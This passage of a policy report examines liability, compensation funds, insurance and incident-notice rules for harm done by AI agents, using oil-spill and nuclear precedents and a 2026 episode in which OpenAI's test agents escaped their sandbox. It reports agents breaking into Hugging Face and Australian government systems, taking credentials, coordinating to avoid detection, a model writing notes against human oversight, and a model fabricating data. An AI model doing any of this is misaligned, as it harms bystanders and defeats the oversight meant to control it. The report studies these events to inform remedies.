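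The Act also covers lost profits that ordinary negligence law usually leaves uncompensated. For example, hotels and fishing crews can claim the profits they lose when oil damages beaches and fish they don't own.

A claimant normally asks the company first. The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* lets a claimant who has not been paid within 90 days either sue or apply to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, according to a 2010 summary of the law. A tax on each barrel of oil provides most of the fund's money. The fund had an estimated $9.7 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills*, and can spend up to $1 billion on one incident.

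The Act also caps the damages a company must pay. In 2010 the cap for an offshore drilling site was $75 million, on top of all clean-up costs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap does not apply if the company's gross negligence or breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the company fails to report the spill or cooperate with the response.

The largest test came on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and oil began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which owned most of the well, waived the limit on its liability. It started paying claimants 13 days after the explosion and had paid $399 million by late August. Under an agreement with President Obama, BP also promised $20 billion for claims and handed claims processing to the Gulf Coast Claims Facility. The facility was run by Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer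 who had managed the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks.

*Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), BDO Consulting's audit for the US Department of Justice, reports that the facility paid more than $6.2 billion to over 220,000 people and businesses in about a year and a half, an average of about $28,000. Of that money, 96.8% was for lost earnings and profits. To clear a backlog, staff at times based payments on the amount requested if an individual asked for less than $5,000 or a business for less than $25,000.

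The facility rejected about 60% of claimants. Some probably had no losses from the spill, since claims came from all 50 states and 39 foreign countries. But many others may have lacked the right paperwork. Claimants outside the worst-affected places and industries often had to produce a document from the time linking their loss to the spill. Only 2.8% of the individuals and 11.3% of the businesses asked for one could provide it. BDO Consulting also found errors that had cost almost 7,300 claimants a total of more than $64 million, which the facility agreed to pay.

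Claimants also had reason to question the facility's independence, because BP funded it. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that a federal judge ordered BP in February 2011 to stop describing Feinberg as "neutral". Claimants who accepted a final payment had to give up their right to sue, a hard choice for anyone who needed money immediately.

A court-supervised settlement replaced the facility in 2012. BP expected the settlement to cost $7.8 billion, but payments had already reached $7.9 billion by mid-2016, according to the Associated Press' *Payments From 2012 BP Settlement $7.9B So Far*. BP complained that the administrator was paying businesses for losses the spill had not caused. Courts rejected that argument, Biz New Orleans' *$5B In BP Oil Spill Settlement Payments So Far* reported. The programme did not close until January 2021.

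### Nuclear power

Electricity companies in the 1950s hesitated to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit their liability and make sure some money would be available to the public.

The owner of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of insurance, which cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the insurance and the owners' contributions would total about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to provide anything beyond that.

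The pool would pay this money over several years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners need pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. At that rate, paying their full share would take more than six years. The limit protects owners from a sudden bill but could delay compensation for victims.

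After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must give up most of their legal defences, so claimants do not have to prove carelessness. Ordinary state law still covers smaller accidents, and it covered even the worst American one, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Even so, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also funded a $20 million settlement in 1981, mainly for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake’s Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance*. By the time the last lawsuits ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had reached about $71 million.

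No American accident has yet cost enough to reach the shared pool, so nobody knows how well it would work. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be limited to $47.8 billion.

### What transfers to AI agents

People can usually trace an oil slick or a radiation leak to its source, but linking a particular loss to the slick or leak can be much harder. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the Three Mile Island accident, and the courts dismissed their claims for lack of evidence that radiation had caused the illnesses.

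When AI agents cause harm, the source often can't be identified. DseWiki's moderator could see which pages to delete but not who was responsible for them. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay for "mystery spills" when nobody can identify the ship. A fund supported by several AI developers could likewise pay a website operator before anyone knew whose agents had posted there. It would still need evidence that an agent, rather than a human spammer, did the damage.

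AI harms also differ in that they may be either very small or enormous. At the Gulf facility's peak, its two largest contractors had more than 3,400 people working on claims. Spending $500 to assess a claim is reasonable for a $28,000 payment but excessive for a volunteer who lost $200 worth of time, so small claims need fixed rates and very little paperwork.

The AI industry has too few large developers to easily copy the Price-Anderson nuclear pool, which raises $15 billion by charging 95 reactors $158 million each. Five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match it, and the one that caused the disaster might be bankrupt. Smaller developers could contribute less, much as the nuclear scheme exempts reactors below 100 megawatts, but that would leave more for the largest ones to pay.

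A limit on liability can also act as a subsidy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would remove the danger. Without a limit, the developer's expected liability is $100 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the law limits liability to $1 billion, the expected liability falls to $10 million a year, and the developer saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $90 million in expected annual harm.

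The subsidy is smaller if the developer could not have paid the full damages anyway. Even with no legal limit, a developer worth $2 billion would have an expected liability of only $20 million a year. If the law set the limit at $2 billion but required insurance for the full amount, victims would lose nothing from the limit and would be more certain to be paid.

Supporters of Price-Anderson make a similar argument about certainty, and they add that the nuclear industry would not have existed without the liability limit. The second argument is weak for AI because developers are already spending vast sums on advanced models without one. A government would therefore have little reason to offer a limit unless it got something valuable for bystanders in return.

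### The stick, the carrot and the net

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts policies for harm caused by AI agents into three groups. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is protection from liability for developers that adopt safeguards, and the "net" is compensation without proof of fault. Haykel is an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

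Negligence liability compensates for losses and deters carelessness, but courts have few settled standards for judging whether an agent's developer was careful. American states also differ widely in how they treat claimants who were careless themselves. California only reduces their damages. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a storage account holder who was even slightly at fault for leaving a password exposed could be barred from recovering anything in a negligence claim.

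Haykel suggests that legislatures could presume a developer liable if its agent caused harm by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had complied with the relevant standards or, if there were none, that it had reasonable safeguards. This rule would help bystanders most if somebody other than the developers wrote the standards.

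Offering developers protection from liability is meant to prevent harm by getting them to open their work to inspection. In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed letting private organisations, licensed by the state's attorney general, certify developers that passed safety audits. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. In Congress the same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposed protecting developers from claims over errors their systems made while doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals were using them. In return, developers would have to publish details of how their systems worked and failed.

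Haykel doubts that audits are ready for this job. Auditors may be lenient to win developers' business, and a rigorous audit can become outdated within weeks. Even a careful developer's own checks can fail. In February 2025 an OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on groceries without permission, although OpenAI had designed safeguards to prevent this.

More broadly, bystanders would lose a right in exchange for a benefit they never asked for. Under SB 813, a pedestrian injured by a certified developer's agent could have lost a strong claim. Haykel describes a better version, based on a suggestion by Weil, that would protect developers only from claims by customers and others who have contracts with them, so bystanders would keep all their claims.

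The Oil Pollution Act offers another incentive by limiting a company's liability only if it follows safety rules, reports the spill and cooperates. A similar rule for AI could withdraw protection from a developer that hid an incident. This would partly address Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them.

A compensation fund can pay quickly because claimants only have to show that they suffered a covered loss. An American fund for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s on roughly this basis. But insurers and fund managers have little data on how often AI agents cause harm or how much that harm costs, so they could easily charge too much or too little.

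A voluntary fund could also lose its safest members. Suppose four careful developers each cause $1 million in claims a year and a fifth causes $6 million. If they share the $10 million bill equally, each pays $2 million. The careful developers would each save $1 million by leaving, and the fifth would be left to pay all its own claims. Compulsory membership would stop the careful developers from leaving, but they would still be paying for the fifth's carelessness.

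Haykel therefore favours combining the approaches. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund already does this by paying victims when the responsible company will not, then trying to recover the money from that company. This looks like the best model for agents, since it separates when the victim gets paid from who finally bears the cost.

### Where insurers stand

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, if they arise from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI, although AIG said it had no plans to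 use the exclusions at that time.

Insurers mainly fear that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million every year. If all the businesses rely on the same model and one flaw affects them together, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and then $1 billion in one year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

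In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a start-up called Armilla. The policies cover claims by customers and outsiders if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover, so the policies could also encourage better testing. But it is unclear whether they would pay if an agent performed its task well but broke into someone's server along the way.

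The largest developers need more insurance than insurers readily provide. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the owner of a single nuclear plant must buy.

Exclusions matter to bystanders mainly when the defendant is small. OpenAI could pay for Hugging Face's clean-up without insurance, but a travel firm whose booking agent disrupted a hotel's computers might not be able to. Ordinary American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson requires other insurance in their place, and there is no comparable requirement for AI.

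Insurance may also be unavailable if a bystander proves that the company acted wilfully. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the policyholder's wilful act, though they can pay for negligence. A bystander who shows that a company deliberately let its agents continue an intrusion might therefore win the case but lose access to the insurance money.

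Many bystanders will have to rely on their own insurance. A company with a cyber policy can often claim for forensic work and restoring its systems, and its insurer may then pursue the developer. A volunteer who runs a wiki is unlikely to have such a policy.

### A possible fund for small claims

A fund for losses of up to $5,000 would help bystanders whose losses fall below the usual threshold for suing under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It could pay for clean-up work at the Equifax settlement's rate of $25 an hour, plus reasonable expenses. Claimants would not have to prove fault, and they could still sue for any loss the fund did not cover.

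The claimant would send the fund an edit history, server records or similar evidence. Developers would have 30 days to search their logs for a match, and the fund would pay valid claims within 60 days whether or not developers found a match. A developer whose agent was responsible would repay the fund. A levy on all developers would cover claims that nobody could trace to a developer and claims against bankrupt developers.

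The fund need not cost much. Suppose it receives 5,000 valid claims a year, averaging $500 each, and spends $100 handling each one. Its total annual cost would be $3 million. If the fund could use developers' logs to identify the agent in 80% of cases, the responsible developers would repay $2.4 million, and the levy would have to raise only the remaining $600,000.

Because claims would need little paperwork, some people would exaggerate their hours, and others might blame agents for ordinary spam or send an agent to attack their own website. But checking every claim could cost more than the fraud. If the fund received 1,000 claims for $250 each and one in ten was false, it would lose $25,000, while checking them all at $60 each would cost $60,000. The fund would do better to check a random sample and look closely at repeat claimants.

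Matching claims to developers' logs would also catch many false ones. It would not help with open-weight models, because running one leaves no records with the developer. Claims involving these models would need stronger evidence from the website and perhaps a lower maximum payment.

Moral hazard is the risk that people become less careful because someone else will pay for the damage. If five developers shared all claims equally, one that could prevent $500,000 in claims by spending $200,000 would save itself only $100,000, so it would have no financial reason to act. Making each developer repay the claims its own agents caused would solve this, because the developer would save the full $500,000.

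But repayment means a developer could save money by searching its logs badly. The fund would need the power to have an independent auditor repeat some of the searches, and could charge a developer several times the original claim for a match it should have found. Website operators might also become less careful, but $25 an hour is hardly enough to make anyone want large numbers of unwanted posts.

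The levy should depend on how much computing power each developer uses to run agents. A levy on revenue would be simpler to check, but it would miss internal tests, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face earned no money. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of risk, because a large group of agents doing office work may be much safer than a small group searching for security flaws. The fund could therefore charge a higher rate for tests of dangerous skills.

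Developers should not set the rate, since they would gain from keeping it low. The dispute over Feinberg's neutrality shows that funding alone can damage trust. Leaving each renewal to legislators is also risky. The US Congress let the oil tax lapse for all of 2019, although the fund had enough in reserve to continue. A public agency could instead adjust the levy every year by a fixed formula, such as the previous year's untraced claims plus a reserve of 50%. If those claims came to $600,000, the levy would be $900,000, and any money left over would reduce the next year's levy.

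## Notice: who must be told, and how soon

Almost every remedy depends on the bystander knowing that somebody's agent caused the harm. A bystander who doesn't know can't sue the right company, ask it for help or block its agents. DseWiki's moderator spent six weeks deleting posts without knowing whose agents had written them. Fortune reported that the posting stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests somebody at the company knew about the wiki by then. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Outside researchers had published their findings the day before.

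Notice means telling an affected party or an authority that an incident happened, when it happened, and what it affected. An affected party that has been told can repair the weakness, replace stolen keys and decide whether to make a claim. An authority can compare reports from several companies, investigate, and warn organisations that may be affected next. A developer might also owe the public an account. A public announcement can reach victims the developer has not identified, and customers and researchers can learn from it how the agents behave.

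A developer can perform one of these duties and neglect the others. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, 2026, and the public on July 21, but it was less clear what the company had told the authorities. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had reported the matter to federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

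### Data-breach notification and its gap

Data-breach law is the nearest thing to a general duty of notice. California's statute, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003. A business that owns or licenses certain personal data must tell California residents if an unauthorised person has acquired their data, or probably has. Since January 2026 the business has had 30 days from discovering the breach to do this, with more time if the police need it or if the business is still working out the extent of the breach. If it has to notify more than 500 residents, it must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of telling them. A business that only stores the data for somebody else must tell the owner immediately.

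Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation in control of personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay, though the authority usually hears first. The organisation can supply the details to the authority in stages, so it doesn't need to know everything within 72 hours.

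US securities law is meant to inform investors. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had listed shares in July 2026, so the rule didn't apply. If OpenAI had been listed, its investors might well have cared that agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. They would probably have cared much less about a few million dollars of clean-up costs at another company.

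All of these rules bind the organisation whose data or systems an intruder reached, not the company whose agent was the intruder. Suppose a developer's agents copy 10,000 customers' records from an online shop in California. The shop must write to all 10,000, which would cost $20,000 at $2 a letter. The breach statute doesn't even require the developer to tell the shop. If the shop never notices the intrusion, its 30 days never begin, and the customers hear nothing, even though the developer may have a complete record of what its agents took.

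Breach laws also mostly cover personal data, so they would not apply to the program files on Services Australia's server or the unwanted pages on DseWiki, no matter who had the duty to give notice.

The images that agents posted online are an exception, because OpenAI itself held them. If an image showed an identifiable person in the EU, OpenAI probably had to consider the 72-hour rule. If the risk was high, the regulation would entitle that person to a warning, whether or not they had a ChatGPT account. An organisation can make a public announcement instead if reaching people individually would take disproportionate effort.

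OpenAI's business customers, unlike bystanders, can also rely on a contract. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' legal documents, reproduces a clause in which OpenAI promises to notify a customer "without undue delay" after learning of a breach of that customer's personal data.

### Rules written for AI

California, New York and the EU have each passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents.

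| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Close to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
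| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incident" | 15 days, and as little as 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

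None of them requires the developer to tell the bystander.

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, including OpenAI. Most of the categories in its definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm. They cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or after a developer loses control of a model. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm at Hugging Face was far below these thresholds. Even an intrusion that destroyed $900 million of property would fall outside these categories if it injured nobody.

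KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the part of the definition that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym measures whether models can exploit software.

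There is some evidence of concealment. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the agents had shown concern about being caught and had coordinated to avoid detection. For the law not to apply, OpenAI would therefore probably have had to argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. It had a good argument, since the agents were only looking for test answers, but calling the incident a "warning shot" for the world would have counted against it.

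If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. Hugging Face might have learned nothing from the report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. Members of the public can also report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but that is little use to a website operator who doesn't know an agent was involved.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act was not yet in force in July 2026, and if it had been, the main difference would have been its shorter deadline. The bill the legislature originally passed fit the facts better, because it covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. But it set a very high threshold for critical harm, at 100 deaths or serious injuries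 or $1 billion in damage.

EU law came closest to requiring a report, but its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would not have covered a security test and don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

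Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI has signed the accompanying code of practice, which gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving the model. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its initial report would have been due on 25 July.

OpenAI could have pointed out that the AI Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, which probably excludes the research model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. OpenAI could also have pointed out that the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Lost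 working time at a software company fits that definition poorly, even though the code's list of deadlines mentions cyberattacks. The AI Office would ordinarily have kept any report confidential, so Hugging Face would still have depended on OpenAI to get in touch.

### How OpenAI gave notice

OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after its own security alert of 19 July, which is fast. But agents had first run their code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time between then and the alert, because a deadline that runs from discovery would not yet have started.

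OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows how much the two companies needed each other to work out what had happened. When OpenAI's staff asked about the credentials they had found, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account that OpenAI was examining. Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI's staff a known incident to compare with their own evidence.

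The Australian agencies waited much longer. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare case and 84 days after the agent got in. According to Information Age, the email arrived at 2.42 am at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during their daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

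In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the way OpenAI gave notice "unacceptable". His government did not respond quickly either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites a Guardian report that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. OpenAI could have shortened that part of the delay by telephoning.

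OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The notice was also inaccurate despite the delay. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in the account it published on 28 September, it said the model had retrieved some. Anyone at the agency who relied on the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

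OpenAI conceded on 6 October that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee that day and outlined changes including immediate incident reporting (Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*). "Immediate" could mean within hours of the first suspicion or within hours of finishing an investigation, and for Services Australia those two points were about a month apart.

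### The review of old records

OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing its past training and tests after the Hugging Face break-in. Zahn reports that the company is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records, using roughly 7,000 AI chips and spending more than $500,000 a day. AI models search the records and narrow the results in three further passes, then human investigators examine the remaining cases. OpenAI expects the work to take months, according to Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

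By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. If OpenAI can't tell whether data was meant to be public, it leans towards sending a notice.

Receiving a notice therefore doesn't prove that a breach occurred. OpenAI stresses that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed", and some recipients had only unwanted posts to deal with. The figure of 100 counts organisations with something to check. It may also undercount those affected, because the review is unfinished and TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company expects to notify more.

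OpenAI deserves some credit for the search, which none of the laws in the table clearly required. But it was an expensive way to find victims, costing $500,000 a day, or $15 million over thirty days. If that were enough to find 100 organisations, each would have cost $150,000 to find, probably far more than most of them lost. Monitoring agents while they work would usually be cheaper and would give victims a warning while they could still act on it.

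Most developers could not afford a search on this scale, and the present rules give them little reason to try. The reporting periods in SB 53 and the breach laws begin when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that never looks may never have to report. A better rule would also start the reporting period when a reasonable developer would have discovered the incident. A regulator would then have to judge how much searching is reasonable, much as a court judges reasonable care in a negligence case.

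### The disclosure framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism over DseWiki with a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports, which appeared in September. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" without a systematic approach.

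The reports are more useful to researchers than to bystanders. In one case, a new model in training wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. This happened 27 times, and nobody outside the company was involved. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed credentials without authorisation, failed to find the figures, and made up the data. This shows researchers that a model may combine an intrusion with a fabrication, but the owner of the credentials needs a private message saying which ones the model used.

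The framework is also voluntary. OpenAI decides which incidents to publish, and says the industry has no common standard for doing so, though it wants to develop one with other developers, researchers and regulators. For now, a company that discloses a lot can look more dangerous than one that discloses nothing. KQED reported in the week of OpenAI's announcement that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, but that other developers might have had failures they did not disclose. A compulsory rule would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing because every developer would have to report.

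### The attorneys general's letter

The attorneys general of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, have demanded more transparency from OpenAI. In a joint letter, they told the company to preserve all documents, data and communications that might be relevant to the Hugging Face incident. They also asked it to protect employees from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says the coalition believes OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

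The demand to preserve records may help bystanders most. OpenAI notified Services Australia in September about something an agent did in June, and it could do so only because the records still existed. A developer that routinely deleted its agents' records after 30 days would have had nothing to search. Protecting employees could also help, since they may know about an incident long before the company announces it.

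But the announcement doesn't list notice to individual victims among the demands. It also says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, when the company was running it internally.

### Objections

A false alarm usually costs little compared with the loss that an early warning can prevent. If an agency needs 20 hours at $100 an hour to check a notice, and an early warning of a real intrusion saves it $50,000, the notice is worth sending when the chance of a real intrusion is above 4%. But too many notices could be almost as bad as too few, because each one takes time to investigate and people who receive a series of trivial warnings may ignore a serious one. For a website that received a single stray post, a warning might save only a few dollars, so a short message with no urgency would be enough.

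OpenAI's message to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, shows how to treat a doubtful case. OpenAI thought the agents had retrieved only public statistics and that the activity fell below its threshold, but it told the institute anyway. Such a notice does little harm if the developer clearly explains that it probably found nothing serious. Minor incidents don't each need a public announcement. A quarterly list, sorted by type and with the number of organisations affected, would be more informative.

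Developers may also fear incriminating themselves. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people, not companies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Braswell v United States* (1988). The practical worry is that a notice will become evidence in a lawsuit, and Ramakrishnan's argument that liability discourages disclosure applies here.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act offers a partial solution. The authorities may use a company's breach notification against it in criminal or fining proceedings only with the company's consent. A law on AI incidents could protect reports to regulators in the same way, but it shouldn't stop bystanders from using a notice to claim compensation for their losses, because they may have no other evidence.

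A notice doesn't have to admit fault. In the Medicare email, OpenAI described what its model had done without discussing whether anyone at the company had been careless. Keeping quiet can also be legally riskier than giving notice. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach.

The most serious objection is that early details can help attackers. If OpenAI had published how its agents got into a server before the owner had repaired it, anybody could have broken in the same way. The usual solution in computer security is to tell the maker of the faulty software privately and publish later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), published nine months before the Medicare incident, covers how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. After the July break-in,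 OpenAI privately reported several flaws to the maker of the software its agents had used to reach the internet.

That practice may explain part of what went wrong in Australia. OpenAI presented its email to Services Australia as a report of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the kind of address that receives such reports. An intrusion that has already happened calls for a more urgent message, to more senior people, than the discovery of a vulnerability.

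The risk of helping attackers is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim. A private message about a leaked key lets its owner cancel it within minutes without revealing anything to attackers. Suppose that each day the key still works, there is a 1% chance that somebody will use it to cause a $100,000 loss. OpenAI took 29 days to write to Services Australia after documenting the case. Over that many days, the chance of the loss would be about 25%, and the expected loss about $25,000.

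Early information will sometimes be wrong, but a developer can correct it. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable of its two models as "pre-release". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Readers could easily cope with that correction, but mistakes about which keys an agent took are more dangerous. A developer that isn't sure which keys were taken should tell the recipient to replace them all.

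### What a useful notice would contain

The EU's 72-hour rule is a sensible starting point, with the 72 hours counted from when the developer has good reason to think its agent affected an outsider. The developer could send what it knows by then and add to it later. OpenAI met that standard in the Hugging Face case but missed it by about four weeks in the Australian one.

California's data breach statute requires five headings in a notice: what happened, what information was involved, what the company is doing, what the recipient can do, and where to get more information. A notice about an AI agent could use the same headings if the developer first identified itself and acknowledged that the agent was its own.

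The "what happened" part should give the start and end times, with the time zone, and the account names and internet addresses the agent used, so that the recipient can search its own records. The two companies confirmed the link this way in July. The developer should list what the agent read, copied, changed or left behind, and state separately what it hasn't yet been able to check. The developer should also confirm whether the activity has stopped and whether it has kept the logs, even if it can't release them yet. The advice on what to do should be specific enough to follow the same day, for example by naming the keys to replace. The notice should end with the date of the next update and the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

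The developer should make sure someone reads the notice by sending it to the organisation's security team, asking for a reply, and telephoning if none arrives within a day. If the victim is a government agency, the developer should also alert the national cybersecurity authority.

A volunteer needs much less. In June, two sentences on DseWiki's front page would have been enough to tell the moderator that the posts came from OpenAI's agents and whom to contact. The moderator could then have written back to demand that the posting stop.

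## Repair in kind: the agents' logs and computing power

Repair in kind means compensating for harm with something other than money, such as the agents' logs, computing power or technical help. A bystander that knows whose agents caused the harm can ask the developer for this as well as money. Hugging Face asked for logs and computing power, but OpenAI offered mainly technical help.

### Delangue's two demands

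Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives after the break-in and published his requests on X on 25 July 2026, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the logs so that "the entire research community can study what happened". He also asked for $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. This would go mainly to the developers and researchers who use the platform, rather than to the company itself. Constantin points out in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) that Delangue did not ask for cash.

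Delangue argued that the first cyberattack by autonomous agents deserved an unprecedented response. TechSpot reports that some security researchers blamed ordinary human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated its test environment properly. Both views could be right. Poor isolation would explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack. Researchers need the logs to study why they did.

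Delangue preferred not to sue. He told CNN on 31 July that a "tiny startup" of about 200 people didn't necessarily have the legal resources or the will for a court case (quoted in Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He called his talks with OpenAI "good conversations", but also reminded viewers that the attack was a crime.

OpenAI replied on 25 July that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. Two days later it had not publicly agreed to either request, according to *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026). In late August it published a technical report, which was 37 pages long according to Fortune (2026), and a summary with short extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. The summary does not mention the $100 million or a release of the full logs.

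Others besides Delangue asked for the logs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works for a competitor, called for a detailed transcript. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI with 28 colleagues on 10 August to ask it to publish the logs. OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to the reports it and others had published. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called this insufficient because the company still hadn't released the logs.

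### Who needs the logs, and for what

People want an agent's logs to clean up after the harm, to prove a claim, or to learn how to prevent a repeat. Each purpose requires different records, so a developer could reasonably give a victim something it would not publish.

| Recipient | Main use | Records needed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Cleaning up and proving a claim | Everything the agents did on its systems or with its data | Within days |
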